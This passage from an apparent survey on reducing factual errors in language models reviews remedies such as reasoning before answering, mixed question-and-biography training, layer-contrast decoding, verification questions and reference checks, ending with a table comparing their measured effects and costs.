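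Reasoning can also introduce errors. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On the SimpleQA questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when all of these facts were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers were still correct less often when the reasoning contained a false fact, but the difference was smaller. Some of that difference could be noise, because the groups contained as few as ten answers.

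Keeping only the reasoning with true facts raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. This result is useful evidence for training, but the filtering is impractical for everyday use, because a system that can search for every intermediate fact could usually search for the answer directly.

More reasoning does not always reduce errors. On Fan and colleagues' legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting. Greater effort produced more detailed answers with more references, which created more opportunities for error. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) argues that models learn to reason mainly on mathematics and code, so they do not use their best reasoning for recall unless a prompt asks for it. It reports that further training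 on factual questions can improve this.

These studies count all errors together. Hu and colleagues came closest to testing near misses directly, by asking models to choose between two similar scientists. More reasoning greatly reduced Claude's errors on this task but barely helped GPT-5.2. Reasoning mostly corrects errors, but it can also lead models to abstain. GPT-5.2, for example, declined to answer more questions about obscure works when it reasoned.

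### Training facts in the form of questions

A model can memorise a sentence and still be unable to answer a question about it. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) studied this using three models of 2.8 to 4 billion parameters and short biographies of 10,000 invented people. In two-stage training, a model first learned all the biographies and then trained on questions about half of the people. In mixed training, it learned from the same biographies and questions shuffled together. The researchers then tested each model with questions about the other half, whose biographies it had seen without any accompanying questions.

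Mixed training gave accuracy more than 38 percentage points higher than two-stage training. Both models had memorised the biographies, but they differed in how well they could retrieve the facts. After mixed training, a biography and a question about the same fact produced similar internal vectors, so the model could use the question to retrieve the stored fact. For one attribute in the Llama model, this similarity passed the threshold that separated successful from failed recall for 76% of people, compared with 20% after two-stage training. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, because reducing errors on both formats at once favours one shared representation, while learning them in turn can produce two.

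This is a promising remedy for facts that a developer wants to add, such as a company's own records. It corrects answers without making the model decline more questions, and it requires questions about only some of the facts. The study scored exact matches, so it does not show whether the remaining errors were near misses. Its subjects were also much simpler than real people with overlapping histories.

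### Contrasting layers

If a model has the right answer but a familiar rival has the higher score, a different way of choosing the token might help. *DoLa* (2023), by Chuang, Xie and colleagues, compares the final layer's probabilities with those of an earlier layer, which it chooses anew for each token. For each plausible token $y$, it computes

$$\log p_{\text{final}}(y) - \log p_{\text{early}}(y)$$

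and favours the token with the highest result. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Washington State gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.40 at the early layer and 0.50 at the end, and "Olympia" 0.02 and 0.30. (These numbers are invented.) The scores are 0.22 for "Seattle" and 2.71 for "Olympia", so the model gives the correct answer. The idea is that general associations appear early, while specific facts arrive late.

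The method raised the scores of early Llama models by 12 to 17 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Later findings suggest it is less useful for near misses. Huang, Li and colleagues found that confident wrong answers also gain their lead in the last few layers, so contrasting layers would favour them too. In their tests, a method of this type was one of the five filters that removed few near-certain errors. Ruscio and Thompson found that the right answer can sometimes be read from the middle layers but then loses to a wrong one. Subtracting such a layer could lower the right answer's score further. The method also needs access to the model's internal layers, which most commercial services do not provide.

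### Checking the answer

Asking a model a separate question about one fact can expose an error in a longer answer. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues had a model draft an answer, write questions to check it, answer those questions and then revise the draft. If a draft list of politicians born in New York includes Michael Bloomberg, the model writes the question "Where was Michael Bloomberg born?" and may correctly answer Boston. On one set of list questions, this method cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68. The average number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38, so the method worked mainly by deleting names.

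Self-checking is unlikely to catch a stable near miss, because the model will probably give the same wrong answer to the verification question. A second model may help, but only if it does not make the same error, and models trained on similar web text may well make it.

External evidence makes either kind of check more useful. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested whether models could find near misses made by swapping details, such as putting LG's television software, webOS, in place of Samsung's Tizen. Adding search results helped five Qwen3 models detect, locate and correct the false details, but stronger models gained little.

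*PRISMA* (2026), a system of several cooperating models, shows how a check can lead to a correction. The system was asked when the author of a sixteenth-century pamphlet died. It correctly identified the author as the Scottish reformer John Knox but answered 1790, the year a philanthropist of the same name died. A checking model detected the mix-up and suggested a more specific search, which produced the correct year, 1572. This single example does not show how often such checks succeed.

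References are easier to check because they have separate fields. If a program such as SourceVerify, which Smith and colleagues used, finds that every field except the year matches the real record, it has found a near miss and can supply the right year. SourceVerify failed to confirm some real papers whose references had a wrong detail, so a failed check should prompt a correction where possible, not automatic deletion.

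A reference can have correct bibliographic fields and still not support the claim. The verdicts of Fan and colleagues' automatic judge matched people's 97.0% of the time on whether a reference was correct, but only 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the content. The two human annotators agreed with each other on support 92.5% of the time.

### Comparing the remedies

The table also includes remedies from earlier sections: the decoder that subtracts the common answer, self-distillation during fine-tuning, the cap on confidence in preference training, popularity data, declining to answer when two answers conflict, and refusal training. The best results were measured on different models and questions, so they cannot be used to rank the remedies.

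| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Best measured effect | Main cost | What happens to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Fact missing or not recalled | Accuracy up from 41% to 75% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | About 1 cent per question, and delay | Mostly corrected |
| Filtering documents by version | Retrieval of a similar document | 11 to 20 correct out of 20 | Labelling every document | Corrected |
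| Retiring old values in personal memory | Outdated entries | Affected prompts down from 70% to 0% | Needs accurate labels | Removed from the prompt |
| Reasoning first | Stored fact not recalled | 40–65% of such facts recovered | More computation, and possible false steps | Mostly corrected |
| Mixed training | Questions do not reach stored facts | Over 38 points higher accuracy | Writing questions and retraining | Corrected |
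| Contrasting layers | Familiar rival favoured at the output | 12–17 points on TruthfulQA | Access to internal layers | Corrected |
| Verification questions | Slips in longer answers | Wrong names per list down from 2.95 to 0.68 | Extra model calls, and some correct names lost | Mostly deleted |
| Field-by-field checks | Wrong details in real references | 94.4% agreement with human ratings | A catalogue of real items | Flagged, and often correctable |
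| Subtracting the common answer | Overshadowing | Accuracy up from 41% to 65% on dating events | Extra model runs | Corrected |
| Self-distillation | New facts damaging old ones | Loss on old facts cut from 15 points to 2 | Extra training | Prevented |
| Capped preference training | Overconfidence from post-training | 35% fewer near-certain errors in a stress test | Retraining | Prevented or made less confident |
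| Popularity data | Overconfidence | Answers sorted correctly up from 77% to 84% | Entity data and a copy of Wikipedia | Flagged |
| Declining when two answers conflict | Guessing | GPT-5's penalised score up from 0.05 to 0.28 | Accuracy down from 49% to 42% | Turned into an abstention |
| Refusal training | Guessing | 82% of new unassociated errors refused | 29.5% of correct answers also refused | Turned into an abstention |
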